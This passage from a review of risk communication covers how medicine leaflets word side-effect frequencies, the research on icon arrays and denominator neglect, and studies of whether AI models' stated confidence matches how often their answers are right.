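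The choice between an exact rate and a band seems to matter more. Yang and colleagues cite an experiment in which 134 people read about tamoxifen with either exact frequencies or bands. Those given exact frequencies made better estimates for two of the four side effects and for the overall chance of having one. A band can mislead even a careful reader, since someone who reads "up to 1 in 10" as the rate for constipation will overestimate the 2.5% risk fourfold. Drug companies sometimes have only rough data, but a deployer that has tested an assistant on 1,000 questions knows the exact result and doesn't need a band.

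European leaflets also change the denominator between headings, from 10 to 100 to 1,000. In the US survey, a quarter of people could not say which of 1 in 10, 1 in 100 and 1 in 1,000 was the largest risk. *Strategies for communicating scientific evidence on healthcare to managers and the population*, a review of reviews, summarises evidence that people compare risks more easily when the denominator stays the same, and that round numbers are easier to understand than decimals.

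The same evidence suggests that a risk seems smaller when it is written with small numbers, as in "1 in 10", than with larger ones. A company could therefore make the same error rate seem lower by writing "3 in 50" or higher by writing "60 in 1,000".

### The case for keeping the words

One argument for the words is that they give the gist, the rough meaning that a reader remembers and acts on. People can't tell from a figure such as "1 in 1,000" whether they should worry. Words also help to organise a long list of side effects, which could become unreadable if each had its own figure. Some people can't use the figures at all. In the US survey, about three quarters of people could not convert 1 in 1,000 to a percentage.

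Büchter and colleagues accept that words may still help people who struggle with numbers, or when a text would otherwise contain too many numbers. They suggest that giving both may be the best compromise because readers' preferences differ. These preferences seem to depend partly on age. In *Exploring health literacy and preferences for risk communication among medical oncology patients*, a survey of cancer patients, people aged 45 to 59 were more likely than those over 60 to want both words and numbers.

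Words without numbers tend to give the wrong gist. Sue Blalock, a researcher at the University of North Carolina, studied descriptions of a drug's benefits and side effects with and without numbers. Descriptions of side effects without numbers conveyed that the drug could cause harm and made people less willing to take it, while descriptions of benefits without numbers made them more willing. A leaflet that used only words for both could therefore distort the decision in both directions.

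The list can keep its order without the words, because "up to 1 in 100 people" works as a heading just as "uncommon" does. The argument about numeracy is stronger, but it may count against keeping the words. *Presenting quantitative information about decision outcomes* also reports that people with weak numeracy are more easily swayed by labels attached to figures. If so, the words may be most misleading for the readers they are supposed to help. Büchter and colleagues list numeracy among the factors that future trials should examine, so this worry is plausible but has little direct evidence behind it.

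Even people who advise against verbal risk labels can use them loosely. *5 ways to help patients understand risk* (Medical Economics, 2025) tells doctors to say "2 in 100" instead of "rare", but 2 in 100 is "common" on the European scale.

### Whether the wording changes symptoms

Expecting a side effect can help bring on symptoms, so a leaflet's wording might affect how people feel as well as how likely they think side effects are. Researchers test this with placebo tablets or creams, which contain no drug that could cause the symptoms.

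In *Positively framed risk information in patient information leaflets reduces side effect reporting* (2018), Webster, Weinman and Rubin gave 203 healthy volunteers in London a placebo and told them it was a well-known tablet. One group's leaflet used standard wording, such as "Common, 1 in 10 people will be affected". The other's used positive framing, which states how many people do not get the side effect, such as "Uncommon, 90% of people will not be affected".

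An hour after taking the tablet, 55 of the 101 people with the standard leaflet (54.5%) blamed it for at least one symptom, compared with 40 of the 102 with the positive leaflet (39.2%). The difference is about 15 percentage points, but it could plausibly be anywhere from about 2 to 29. Neither the total number of symptoms blamed on the tablet nor their severity fell significantly.

The published odds ratio, which compares the odds of blaming the tablet in the two groups, is also puzzling. Webster and colleagues report 0.66, but the raw counts give about 0.54. A statistical adjustment might explain the difference, and both figures favour the positive leaflet.

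A bigger difficulty is that the positive leaflet, as well as changing the framing, replaced "common" with "uncommon" and "1 in 10" with a percentage. Given how people read "common", the change of word could have produced much of the effect.

Webster and Rubin's later experiment, with 1,067 people in England, has the same difficulty. They wrote three leaflets for an imaginary antibiotic: one with current wording, one with positive framing and natural frequencies, and one with positive framing and percentages. The table shows how many people thought they were likely or very likely to get each of three side effects.

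| Side effect | Current wording | Positive wording, as a natural frequency | Current leaflet | Positive, natural frequencies | Positive, percentages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diarrhoea | Very common (more than 1 in 10 people are affected) | Uncommon (8 in 10 people are not affected) | 35% | 8% | 6% |
| Nausea | Common (up to 1 in 10 people are affected) | Very uncommon (9 in 10 people are not affected) | 27% | 8% | 7% |
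| Dizziness | Uncommon (up to 1 in 100 people are affected) | Rare (99 in 100 people are not affected) | 9% | 4% | 3% |

The positive leaflets greatly lowered people's expectations of side effects without making the leaflet seem less credible. But they did not improve people's understanding of the rates. Participants' estimates of how many people out of 10,000 would be affected were no more accurate with the positive leaflet that used natural frequencies than with the current one.

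The leaflet's positive wording, "9 in 10", is also slightly inaccurate. If up to 1 in 10 people get nausea, at least 9 in 10 do not.

The experiment included only people who had read carefully. The survey software assigned 2,865 people to a leaflet, then removed 1,208 for spending less than a minute on it and another 590 for failing a simple attention check, leaving 37% of those who started. A short notice under an AI assistant's chat window would probably get even less attention than a leaflet that people had agreed to read.

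Kube and colleagues tried to separate the effects of framing and number format on symptoms, and used no verbal descriptors in their first laboratory experiment. They gave 179 people a placebo cream, described it as a painkiller and said that it could cause itching. Depending on the group, the experimenter said that itching occurred in 25% of people, that it occurred in 1 out of 4, that it did not occur in 75%, or that it did not occur in 3 out of 4. Only about 11% of participants reported any itching, and the groups did not differ significantly.

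A second laboratory experiment, with 110 people, raised the stated risk to 60% and added a control group that heard nothing about itching. People who heard the warning thought itching was more likely than the control group did, but they did not itch more. Kube and colleagues had failed to produce the nocebo effect they wanted to vary, so their experiments can't show whether wording changes it. They suggest that a soothing cream was a poor choice, and that few people arrive at a laboratory with an itch they could blame on the cream.

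*Minimizing Drug Adverse Events by Informing About the Nocebo Effect* reports a placebo experiment with 44 people, some of whom read a leaflet that explained the nocebo effect. Two minutes after taking the placebo, about 42% of this group reported no symptoms, compared with 15% of those who read a standard leaflet. Oddly, the difference appeared only for symptoms that the leaflet had not listed.

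*Nocebo effects in long-term health conditions*, a 2026 review of experiments with patients, found five studies on side effects from treatment. In one, men with an enlarged prostate reported a sexual side effect more often if their doctors had told them about it. In another, stronger warnings about acupuncture for back pain did not significantly increase reports of harm.

This part of the medicine evidence has no direct equivalent for AI errors. If an AI gives the wrong dose, its answer is wrong whether or not the user expected a mistake. Writing "94 in 100 answers are right" instead of "6 in 100 answers are wrong" therefore can't reduce the number of errors, and it might make people less likely to check.

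### Behaviour and safety

Better estimates are useful mainly if they lead to better decisions, and the trials offer little evidence on that. Büchter and colleagues cite an earlier review of whether telling patients about a medicine's benefits and harms changes what they do, compared with usual care. The review found no significant effect overall, although the results were inconsistent and imprecise. If giving people the information at all has so little measurable effect on behaviour, changing how one sentence expresses a frequency may have an effect too small for a trial to detect.

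Yang and colleagues reached a similar position in October 2026, after reviewing 27 studies of how regulators shape medicine information. They recommend giving numbers and not letting a verbal label dominate the figure beside it. Most of the experiments measured what people could find, understand or estimate straight after reading. The London placebo trial was the only randomised study in the review to measure symptoms as well as stated beliefs. None of the 27 studies directly showed fewer medication errors, harmful drug reactions, hospital admissions or deaths.

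## Experiments with icon arrays and other pictures of risk

Some readers overestimate a risk even when a leaflet gives them the number. A figure such as "4 in 100" makes it easy to think about the 4 people who fell ill and forget the 96 who didn't. An icon array shows both groups in a grid of identical symbols, with the affected cases coloured in.

### How an icon array works

To show a risk of 4 in 100, a designer draws ten rows of ten symbols and colours four of them:

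```
● ● ● ● ○ ○ ○ ○ ○ ○
○ ○ ○ ○ ○ ○ ○ ○ ○ ○
○ ○ ○ ○ ○ ○ ○ ○ ○ ○
○ ○ ○ ○ ○ ○ ○ ○ ○ ○
○ ○ ○ ○ ○ ○ ○ ○ ○ ○
○ ○ ○ ○ ○ ○ ○ ○ ○ ○
○ ○ ○ ○ ○ ○ ○ ○ ○ ○
○ ○ ○ ○ ○ ○ ○ ○ ○ ○
○ ○ ○ ○ ○ ○ ○ ○ ○ ○
○ ○ ○ ○ ○ ○ ○ ○ ○ ○
```

Each symbol stands for one person. A reader can count the four dark symbols or notice how little of the grid they fill. The designer also doesn't have to choose between "4 in 100 get a headache" and "96 in 100 do not", a choice that can sway readers. Schneider, Kerr and colleagues (2023), in *Communication of Statistics and Evidence in Times of Crisis*, suggest icon arrays for this reason.

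An array can show several outcomes at once. *Comparing the impact of an icon array versus a bar graph* used 100 icons for each treatment for a blocked neck artery. Blue icons stood for people who survived without a stroke, orange for those who survived a major stroke, and black for deaths, with the counts printed beside the grid. The invented test of medicine-dose questions would fit the same layout, with 85 icons for fully correct answers, 6 for wrong doses, 4 for missing warnings and 5 for declined questions. Because the array would show each outcome separately, the deployer would not have to decide which ones to call errors.

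### Denominator neglect

Denominator neglect means paying attention to the count and ignoring the total. Garcia-Retamero, Okan and Cokely (2012), in *Using Visual Aids to Improve Communication of Risks about Health*, describe an experiment by Yamagishi that shows this. People thought cancer was more likely to kill when they read that it killed 1,286 people out of 10,000 than when they read that it killed 24.14 out of 100, although the second risk is almost twice as high.

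The same mistake can distort how people judge a treatment. In *Do Icon Arrays Help Reduce Denominator Neglect?*, Garcia-Retamero, Galesic and Gigerenzer (2010) found that people overestimated a drug's benefit when the group of patients who took it was smaller than the group who didn't.

Garcia-Retamero and Galesic tested whether pictures help, using representative samples of 513 people in the United States and 534 in Germany. Participants read about Estatin, an imaginary drug for high cholesterol. In one version, 80 of the 800 patients who did not take the drug died of a heart attack, compared with 5 of the 100 who took it. The drug therefore halves the risk, from 10% to 5%. A reader who compares only the numbers of deaths, 80 and 5, would think it prevents about 94% of deaths.

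Half the participants also saw two icon arrays, in which each circle represented a patient and the black circles represented patients who died. Everyone then estimated how many of 1,000 patients would die with the drug and how many without it. The researchers counted the answers as right only if they implied that the drug reduced deaths by exactly 50%.

| What participants saw | Wrong answers, weak numeracy | Wrong answers, strong numeracy |
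|---|---|---|
| Groups of different sizes, numbers only | 74% | 26% |
| Groups of different sizes, numbers and icon arrays | 42% | 15% |
| Groups of the same size, numbers only | 56% | 6% |

Most of the errors were in the direction that denominator neglect predicts. Among people with weak numeracy, 71% overestimated the drug's benefit when the treated group was the smaller one, and 67% underestimated the benefit when the treated group was larger.

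Using groups of the same size also reduced errors, and for people with strong numeracy it worked better than adding pictures. A deployer that publishes error rates for two kinds of question should therefore give both out of the same total, with or without pictures.

The scoring checked only the ratio between a person's two estimates. Someone who answered 400 deaths without the drug and 200 with it was counted as right, although the correct figures were 100 and 50. The experiment is good evidence that icon arrays help people compare two risks, but weaker evidence that they help people grasp the size of one risk, which is what users need to do with a single AI error rate.

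### Readers who struggle with numbers, language or graphs

*Using Icon Arrays to Communicate Medical Risks* (Galesic, Garcia-Retamero and Gigerenzer, 2009) tested whether icon arrays help people with weak numeracy in particular, in two experiments with 59 people aged 62 to 77 and 112 university students. *Decision making with visualizations* reports that participants answered questions about aspirin's effect on strokes and heart attacks and about an imaginary new drug, and that the icon arrays helped people overcome weak numeracy. The samples were small, but the results of the much larger Estatin experiment are consistent with this finding.

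Pictures may also help people who read in a second language. Garcia-Retamero and Dhami gave similar drug problems to 96 Polish immigrants in Britain, in either Polish or English. Participants who read in English neglected the denominator more than those who read in Polish, and icon arrays improved their answers more. Garcia-Retamero and colleagues suggest that those reading in English ignored the text and relied on the picture.

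But people also differ in graph literacy, the ability to understand graphs. Researchers measure it with a 13-question test on line graphs, bar charts, pie charts and icon arrays. Okan's team divided 168 people into two groups by their scores and gave them problems like the Estatin one. Among people with low graph literacy, 48% of those who saw only numbers answered correctly, compared with 64% of those who also saw icon arrays. Among people with high graph literacy, the shares were 51% and 87%.

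The picture helped people who were good with graphs more than twice as much as it helped those who weren't. An icon array can't replace the number for everyone, and some people may need an explanation of how to read it.

### The shape, order and movement of icons

The most thorough summary of this research comes from Making Numbers Meaningful, a project led by US researchers. It covered 316 articles, published up to 2020, on ways to communicate health probabilities. In several papers in 2025, the team graded the evidence for each conclusion, from "strong" to "insufficient".

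People remember risks better from icons shaped like human figures than from abstract shapes. This is one of the few strong conclusions about memory, and *How Point (Single-Probability) Tasks Are Affected by Probability Format, Part 1* (Ancker, Benda and colleagues, 2025) cites experiments by Kreuzmair's and Zikmund-Fisher's groups that support it. The shape does not seem to change how large the risk looks, according to *How Point (Single-Probability) Tasks Are Affected by Probability Format, Part 2* (Ancker, Benda and colleagues, 2025).

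This advantage may not apply to AI error rates, because each icon would stand for an answer instead of a person. A deployer could use ticks and crosses, but *Asymmetric Shape Variability Biases Proportion Judgments With Icon Arrays* (2026) reports that uneven variation in the icons' shapes can distort people's judgment of the proportion.

Designers sometimes scatter the coloured icons to suggest that chance decides who is affected. *Investigating Perceptual Biases in Icon Arrays* (Xiong, Sarvghad and colleagues, 2022) shows a "risk theatre" that represents an election forecast with 50 blue and 50 red seats, placed at random. In one experiment, people estimated the risk more accurately when the coloured icons were grouped. Of eight findings on whether scattering makes a risk seem larger or more worrying, only one showed an effect. The order may hardly matter with four coloured icons, which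 are easy to count, but 37 are much harder to count when scattered. Xiong and colleagues add that most studies had tried only a random order or one that fills the grid from the top.

Animated and interactive pictures have not helped much either. In an experiment by Fraenkel's group, people remembered a risk better from a number with a still icon array than from an animated slide show or a spinner they could turn themselves. In another experiment, choosing a figure to represent themselves in a moving array slightly increased people's emotional response to the risk. *How to Make Sense of the Making Numbers Meaningful Systematic Review* (Zikmund-Fisher and Ancker, 2025) cites a separate commentary by the same team, with a title that describes the evidence for interactive or animated graphics as insufficient.

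### Whether pictures change how large a risk seems

Ancker and colleagues conclude that people perceive a 4% risk as smaller when they see 4 coloured icons among 96 white ones than when they read "4%" or "4 in 100". They grade the evidence as strong, which seems generous because five of the twelve findings showed no difference.

In most findings, people who read "4 in 100" with an array beside it thought the risk just as large, and worried just as much, as people who read the number alone. If a deployer added an array to "6 in 100 answers are wrong", users would probably not become much more or less alarmed.

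The result changes if the designer leaves out the unaffected cases. People perceive four icons on their own as a larger risk than the same four in a grid of 100, or than "4 in 100" in text. Leaving out the total encourages denominator neglect. Benda, Zikmund-Fisher and colleagues (2025), in *How Difference Tasks Are Affected by Probability Format, Part 2*, also found strong evidence that people are more willing to act on a treatment's benefit when the picture shows only the people who gain from it. A company could exploit this to make its assistant look better by showing only the errors it had eliminated.

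Zikmund-Fisher's group tested another design, which separates the extra risk from the risk people already face. Suppose 10 in 100 people get a symptom without a drug and 13 in 100 get it with the drug. With both numbers and icon arrays, people worried less when they saw the 3 extra cases added to the original 10 than when they compared 13 with 10. The less worrying version is probably fairer, since the drug causes only the extra cases. An AI disclosure could likewise separate out the errors users would have made anyway, but the deployer would first have to test people without the assistant.

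### Understanding, memory and decisions

Older reviews were fairly positive about pictures. *Evidence-based risk communication* (2014) reviewed 91 studies and concluded that icon arrays and bar graphs improved patients' understanding and satisfaction. Clinical articles can sound even more certain. *Beyond Fracture Probability* states that adding icon arrays to numbers substantially improves comprehension, even for people with very low numeracy, and that the benefit lasts.

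The 2025 reviews draw more cautious conclusions because they assess different tasks separately. Benda, Zikmund-Fisher and colleagues (2025), in *How Difference Tasks Are Affected by Probability Format, Part 1*, found strong evidence that adding graphics to numbers helps people calculate the difference between two risks, though it rests on no more than three findings. Ancker and colleagues found only five comparable results on whether adding a full icon array to a number helps people read or remember a single risk. Two showed an improvement, two showed no difference and one showed worse recall.

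That last result may be less worrying than it sounds. *Investigating the presentation of uncertainty in an icon array* describes a clinical study in which patients who saw an icon array alongside the figures remembered the exact numbers less well but understood the gist equally well. PIF's *Communicating benefits, risks and uncertainties* (2023), a British guide for people who write patient information, recommends using pictures for the overall pattern together with numbers for the detail.

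Icons may help people judge the size of a risk. In *Too Worried to Judge*, participants rated medical risks of 20% and 33% on an eight-point scale. They rated the two risks differently when they saw icons but equivalently when they saw written frequencies, which they also found harder to understand. The icons also had a stronger emotional effect, so they may have worried participants more.

People don't agree on which picture they like best. In an online randomised survey, *How Should We Communicate Information Regarding Birth Choices to Women?*, participants preferred an array of 100 human figures and read it correctly most often. But the 2025 reviews found that people tend to prefer bar charts for comparing two risks.

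A picture can improve someone's understanding or memory without changing what they decide. Ancker and colleagues found moderate or strong evidence that three features of single-risk messages influence behaviour or intentions: the "1 in X" format, stories about individual patients, and positive or negative framing. Icon arrays were not among them. For treatments, Benda and colleagues found moderate evidence that a pair of full icon arrays makes people more willing to act than numbers alone do. But most studies measured what people intended to do, not what they did. A deployer can't tell from this evidence whether an icon array would make users check more answers.

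### Fact boxes

A fact box is a short table that shows a treatment's benefits and harms as counts out of the same total. For breast screening, Garcia-Retamero and colleagues cite an estimate that for every 2,000 women screened, one lives longer and 10 healthy women receive a false diagnosis. A fact box would put these figures in neighbouring rows so that readers would see the benefit and the harm together.

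In an experiment by Brick's group, people found particular risks and benefits more easily in a fact box than in a paragraph with percentages. They remembered too little in every format for the memory comparison to be useful. In two experiments by Schwartz's group, people judged side effects to be more likely when they read about them in dense text than in a fact box. However, the text and the box differed in several ways, so the box's table format may not have caused the difference.

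Pictures have no clear advantage over tables for presenting this kind of information. McDowell's group compared tables with icon arrays in two experiments and saw no difference in how well people found or remembered the numbers. Tait's group ran two similar studies, one of which favoured icon arrays and the other tables.

Small changes to a table can affect how well people understand it. Woloshin and Schwartz found that people answered questions about a fact box better when it gave percentages alone than when it gave counts such as "per 1,000" or both formats. This goes against the usual advice to prefer natural frequencies, perhaps because a table already makes the comparison clear. When Mühlbauer's group added instructions on how to read the table, people had more trouble finding single numbers but less trouble finding the differences between them.

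### Very small risks

A grid of 100 icons can't show a risk below 1 in 100 without colouring part of an icon. A risk of 1 in 10,000, the boundary between "rare" and "very rare" on the European scale, needs a grid of 100 by 100. With icons 2 millimetres wide, that grid would be 20 centimetres wide, almost the width of an A4 page. A reader could easily miss the one coloured icon, and a leaflet with 30 side effects would need 30 such grids.

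In one of Zikmund-Fisher's experiments, icon arrays with larger totals also increased people's worry about two rare side effects, but not about two more common ones. A grid of 100 can show a 6% error rate, but the most dangerous errors, such as a tenfold overdose, may be too rare to appear in it, so a deployer would have to describe them separately.

### The words people use for icon arrays

The words in an icon array's caption could mislead readers in the same way as "common" in a leaflet. Translation adds another problem. Rakotondravony, Ding and Harrison (2022) studied how people match words with icon arrays in Arabic, English, French, German and Mandarin in *Probablement, Wahrscheinlich, Likely?*. They recruited 50 native speakers of each language and asked them to imagine drawing a tile at random from a set where an orange tile wins a prize.

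In one task, participants saw a phrase such as "highly unlikely" and coloured a grid of 100 squares to match it. In the other, they saw grids with between 5% and 95% of the squares coloured, and either chose the best description from a list of 17 or 18 phrases or wrote their own.

The number of squares people coloured in the grids differed significantly between the languages for 13 of the 18 phrases. The five exceptions included "almost certain" and "probably not". People coloured about 20 fewer squares for the French version of "likely" than English speakers did for the original, 24 fewer for the Mandarin version and 26 fewer for the German. For a grid that was 40% orange, Arabic speakers used 15 different phrases and Mandarin speakers used 7. People agreed more about grids that were more than 80% orange.

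Some of these differences probably come from the translations. The translators translated "likely" as "possible" in French and "möglich" in German, which both mean "possible". In Mandarin, all three translators agreed on only one of the 18 phrases. A deployer would still have this problem, because its own translators would face the same choices.

The results can't be applied directly to medicine leaflets. The list did not include "common" or "rare", the outcome was a prize instead of a harm, and no grid showed a chance below 5%, the range where most side effects fall. Participants were also inconsistent between the two tasks. For example, they coloured very few squares for "almost no chance" but chose that phrase for grids with more squares coloured.

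### Icon arrays for AI errors

None of these experiments tested an icon array of an AI system's error rate. The Making Numbers Meaningful reviews could not have included such a test, because they excluded information unrelated to health and stopped at 2020. A skin-cancer experiment used a frequency display, but it showed confidence in individual AI answers.

The medicine results may not transfer well to AI error rates, because a patient is like one icon in the grid, while someone who uses an AI assistant gets a new icon with every question. The patient has a 4 in 100 chance of being a coloured icon, but the user's chance of getting at least one wrong answer rises with use. A grid that is 94% white could therefore make a frequent user feel much safer than they are.

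## Measurements of how well AI models' stated confidence matches their errors

An icon array shows the same error rate beside every answer, so users can't use it to decide which answers to doubt. A confidence indicator for each answer could help them decide, but the deployer needs a source for the figures, and the obvious one is the model itself. To test whether a model's confidence figures match its reliability, researchers collect a figure with each answer and then mark the answers.

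### Where a confidence figure comes from

A language model writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step, it calculates a probability for every possible next token. On a multiple-choice question, a researcher can read off the probabilities of "A", "B", "C" and "D" and scale them to add up to 100%. If "C" gets 80%, the model has answered C with 80% confidence.

Confidence is harder to measure in longer answers, because a token probability measures how likely the wording is rather than how likely the claim is to be true. "Take 10 mg twice a day" and "10 mg, morning and evening" mean the same thing, and the model may give each a low probability only because it could have used the other. Lin, Hilton and Evans (2022), in *Teaching models to express their uncertainty in words*, gave this as a reason to look for other measures. Companies that sell access to their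 models also often withhold the token probabilities.

Anyone can measure agreement across repeated answers. A researcher asks the same question ten times, and if seven of the answers are C, the confidence in C is 70%. This takes ten times as much computation as asking once, and a model that gives the same wrong answer every time gets a confidence of 100%.

The remaining methods take the confidence from the model's own text. Researchers can prompt the model to follow its answer with a percentage, such as "Confidence: 73%", or to answer with a phrase such as "possibly C". They have to turn a phrase into a number, using their own judgement or surveys of how people read it.

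*Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (Ulmer, Lorson and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 53 publications on models that express confidence in text. Of the methods reviewed, 61% used numbers and 19% worked confidence words into the answer the way a person would.

### Calculating the calibration error

Suppose an assistant answers 100 questions and states its confidence each time.

| Stated confidence | Answers | Right answers | Share right | Gap | Gap × share of all answers |
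|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 60 | 45 | 75% | 0.15 | 0.15 × 0.60 = 0.09 |
| 60% | 40 | 22 | 55% | 0.05 | 0.05 × 0.40 = 0.02 |

The expected calibration error is the sum of the last column, 0.09 + 0.02 = 0.11. On average, the stated confidence is 11 percentage points away from the share of answers that were right. The general formula is:

ECE = Σ (n / N) × |share right − average confidence|

The sum runs over groups of answers with similar confidence, where n is the number of answers in a group and N is the total number of answers. Researchers usually form the groups by dividing the confidence scale from 0% to 100% into equal parts. If a group contains only a few answers, its share of right answers depends largely on luck, so calibration errors from small tests can be misleading.

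The vertical bars in the formula mean that gaps in opposite directions don't cancel out. If 70% of the answers in the lower group had been right instead of 55%, the assistant would have been too confident in the higher group and not confident enough in the lower one. Its average confidence of 78% would be only 5 points above its accuracy of 73%, but the calibration error would rise to 0.13.

An assistant can be well calibrated even if it states the same confidence for every answer, so researchers also report AUROC. This is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. A score of 1 means every right answer has a higher confidence than every wrong one, and 0.5 is no better than chance. The assistant in the table scores 0.61.

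### Which source is best calibrated

Lin and colleagues were the first to show that a model could learn to state calibrated confidence in ordinary language. They trained GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020, on about 10,000 addition and subtraction problems. Each problem was paired with GPT-3's own answer and a confidence label equal to the model's success rate on that type of problem. An easy problem could therefore get a low label if most problems of its type were hard.

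They then tested the trained model on other kinds of problem. On questions with several right answers, such as naming a prime number below 208, its stated confidence was about 16 points off on average, compared with 34 points for GPT-3's token probabilities. On multiplication and division, its stated confidence was 19 points off, but the token probabilities were only 9 points off, and giving the same figure for every answer would have been 8.5 points off. Training had taught GPT-3 to state useful confidence figures, but their usefulness depended heavily on the kind of question.

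That work is now mainly of historical interest, because most deployers use models without this special training. In November, Terranova, Birch and Ross tested 23 openly available models as released by their developers (*Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs*, 2026). The models came from five families, including Llama 3, Gemma 3 and Qwen3.5, and had from 1 billion to 32 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. Each model answered 1,000 multiple-choice questions in each of seven languages.

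Token probabilities were the best calibrated source, followed by agreement across ten answers, then confidence words. The numbers the models stated, which a deployer could print most easily, were the worst calibrated. The models tended to give multiples of five, and they sometimes stated a confidence below 25% for an answer they had picked from four options, although a blind guess would be right 25% of the time.

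Asking the models for a confidence phrase seems to have worsened the calibration of their token probabilities. The calibration error averaged 0.11 when the models only had to give a letter, and 0.28 when they also had to describe their confidence after seeing some examples.

Multiple-choice questions suit token probabilities unusually well because the whole answer is a single letter. Terranova and colleagues also gave five mid-sized models 500 questions per language without showing the options, which is closer to how people use assistants. The models got only about a quarter of these questions right. Calibration was very poor, with an error of 0.54 for token probabilities and 0.49 for confidence words, and the AUROC scores of about 0.55 were barely better than chance. The study did not test stated numbers in this setting, so the ranking from the multiple-choice test may not hold there.

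Instruction tuning, which trains a raw text predictor to follow requests, made token probabilities and agreement less well calibrated but improved the calibration of stated words and numbers. Larger models were also better calibrated. The strongest commercial models are probably larger than any of the 23 tested, so they may be better calibrated, but the experiment can't show by how much.

### Languages, roles and subjects

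English had the lowest calibration error of the seven languages, averaged over models and methods. The difference was too large to be chance for every language except French. The models also got more answers right in English, which explains part of the difference, but calibration still varied by language after Terranova and colleagues adjusted for accuracy. A deployer that tests its confidence figures only in English could therefore be giving Italian or Japanese users less reliable figures without noticing.

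Another problem with confidence words is that speakers of different languages read them differently, as in the experiment where people coloured grids to match probability phrases. Terranova and colleagues had an AI model write answers with varying degrees of confidence, such as "I guess D". Seven to ten native speakers of each language then gave the lowest and highest chance of being right that they thought the AI was claiming. Italian and Hindi speakers gave the least confident phrases higher values than the others did, and Japanese speakers gave the most confident phrases lower values.

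Speakers of the same language also disagreed. For 20 of the 80 Japanese phrases, the annotators split into two groups whose ranges did not overlap. One of these phrases translates roughly as "I can't assert it, but it may be A". In 12 of the 20 cases the smaller group was a single person, and with so few annotators it is hard to tell a real difference in usage from one person's habit. The same split occurred for 11 of the 80 English phrases and one of the Chinese phrases.

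Even in one language, a model's stated confidence can change with the role it is asked to play. Ulmer and colleagues asked six commercial models, including GPT-4o mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku, the same 250 trivia questions in different roles. These included an employee trying to impress a boss, a suspect under interrogation, and a citizen addressing a monarch.

In a neutral setting, most models either stated no confidence or expressed it only in words or only in numbers. In front of a monarch, they nearly always stated their confidence, often in both forms. Calibration also changed drastically, although the questions were identical. In the worst case, the stated numbers were 44 points off. Some models used words such as "certainly" only for right answers, while others used them more for wrong ones. Ulmer and colleagues found similar changes between school and university subjects.

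Deployers routinely write standing instructions that give an assistant a role, such as a friendly pharmacist or a cautious bank adviser. A calibration test run without those instructions may be a poor guide to how well calibrated the product is in use.

### How models read and use probability words

Words such as "likely" can mislead even when a model uses them consistently, because the model and the reader may attach different numbers to them. In August, *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic, 2026) asked 19 models for the probability of an event described by each of 11 words, ten times per word. It compared the averages with Mosteller and Youtz's synthesis of 20 human studies.

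The models put the words in the same order as people did and gave almost the same values as people for "impossible", "even chance" and "certain". They rated the other eight words higher than people did. The biggest gap was for "possible", which averaged about 51% for the models and 37% for people. The gap was about 2 points larger for negative words such as "unlikely" than for positive ones such as "likely", but chance could explain that difference.

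Petridis and colleagues worry that a patient who reads that a side effect is "unlikely" may think the risk is lower than the model estimated. That is plausible, but their figures for how people interpret such words are decades old and were collected with little context around the words.

They also tested each model's consistency by giving it a number, asking for a matching word, and then asking in a separate conversation what number that word stood for. The second number differed from the original by an average of 4.5 points for GPT-5.5, 6.6 for Claude Opus 4.5 and 15 for Claude Haiku 4.5. A model that ignored the word and always answered 50 would be off by 25 points on average. Four smaller models, including GPT-5.4 nano and Llama 3 8B, did worse than that, so their words preserved almost no information about the original number.

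Asking the models to explain their answers made most of them more consistent but did not bring their answers closer to people's. It also led to some strange failures, such as gpt-oss-20b giving "almost certain" a probability of 1% because it had estimated how likely anyone was to type the text of the question.

A word's meaning can also shift with the sentence around it. In *Perceptions of Linguistic Uncertainty by Language Models and Humans*, Belem, Kelly and colleagues (2024) gave ten earlier models sentences such as "Sonia believes it is unlikely it will rain today" and asked how probable Sonia thought rain was. Seven of the ten matched the typical human answer more closely than individual people did. But when the sentences were about checkable facts, the models mixed up the speaker's confidence with the truth of the claim. The six best models rated the same words 7 points lower on average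 when the claim was false, and for "possible" the difference was almost 50 points. People showed a much smaller effect.

These experiments tested how models read the words, which may have little to do with how models use them. A model could read "very likely" as 85% and still attach it to answers that are right half the time. In October, Duan, Liu and colleagues had GPT-4o answer science exam questions using confidence phrases (*"very likely" Means "uncertain"?*, 2026). They then calculated the value for each phrase that best predicted whether the answer was right. For comparison, they compiled human readings of 115 phrases from earlier studies.

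| Phrase | How people read it | Value fitted to GPT-4o's answers |
|---|---|---|
| Absolutely certain | 92% | 100% |
| Confident | 90% | 84% |
| I think | 63% | 71% |
| Almost certain | 92% | 68% |
| Very likely | 85% | 36% |
| Likely | 66% | 0% |

On these figures, a reader would trust GPT-4o's "very likely" far too much, and "I think" was a slightly better sign than "almost certain".

Duan and colleagues describe the fitted values as the confidence that GPT-4o expresses with each phrase, but the values measure how well the phrase tracked right answers on one set of questions. Some probably rest on very few answers. The 0% for "likely" is hard to believe as a general rule, and "very likely", "can" and "reasonable to assume" all received the same value. Duan and colleagues acknowledge that values for rarely used phrases are unstable, and they tried to steady them by pulling similarly spelled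 phrases together.

The August and October results seem to conflict, but both can be true because only Duan and colleagues checked whether the answers were right. Petridis and colleagues found that models read most words as more probable than people do, which suggests that readers will underestimate the confidence a model expresses. In Duan's data, readers would overestimate how often GPT-4o was right. A user deciding whether to act on an answer needs to know how often such answers are right.

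### Confident answers about invented medicines

An assistant can also express no doubt at all. In *What's in a Name?*, Mo, Yang and colleagues (2026) invented hundreds of drug names by joining made-up stems to real drug endings. "Dimicillin", for example, has the same ending as antibiotics such as ampicillin. They asked models whether each drug was effective for a particular condition. They then took three models' answers that treated the drug as real and used another AI model to look for any sign of doubt, such as "may", a request for clarification or a suggestion that the name was misspelled.

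| Model | No doubt: invented name with a real drug ending | No doubt: wholly invented name | No doubt: real drug |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 98.2% | 100% | 95.0% |
| Meditron3-7B, a medical model | 66.4% | 71.0% | 58.1% |
| OLMo-3-7B | 72.9% | 66.2% | 71.7% |

Between 66% and 98% of the answers that accepted an invented drug-like name expressed no doubt. Gemini's figure was 98%, so it almost never expressed doubt when it accepted such a name. This does not mean Gemini accepted invented names most often, because the percentages exclude answers that rejected them.

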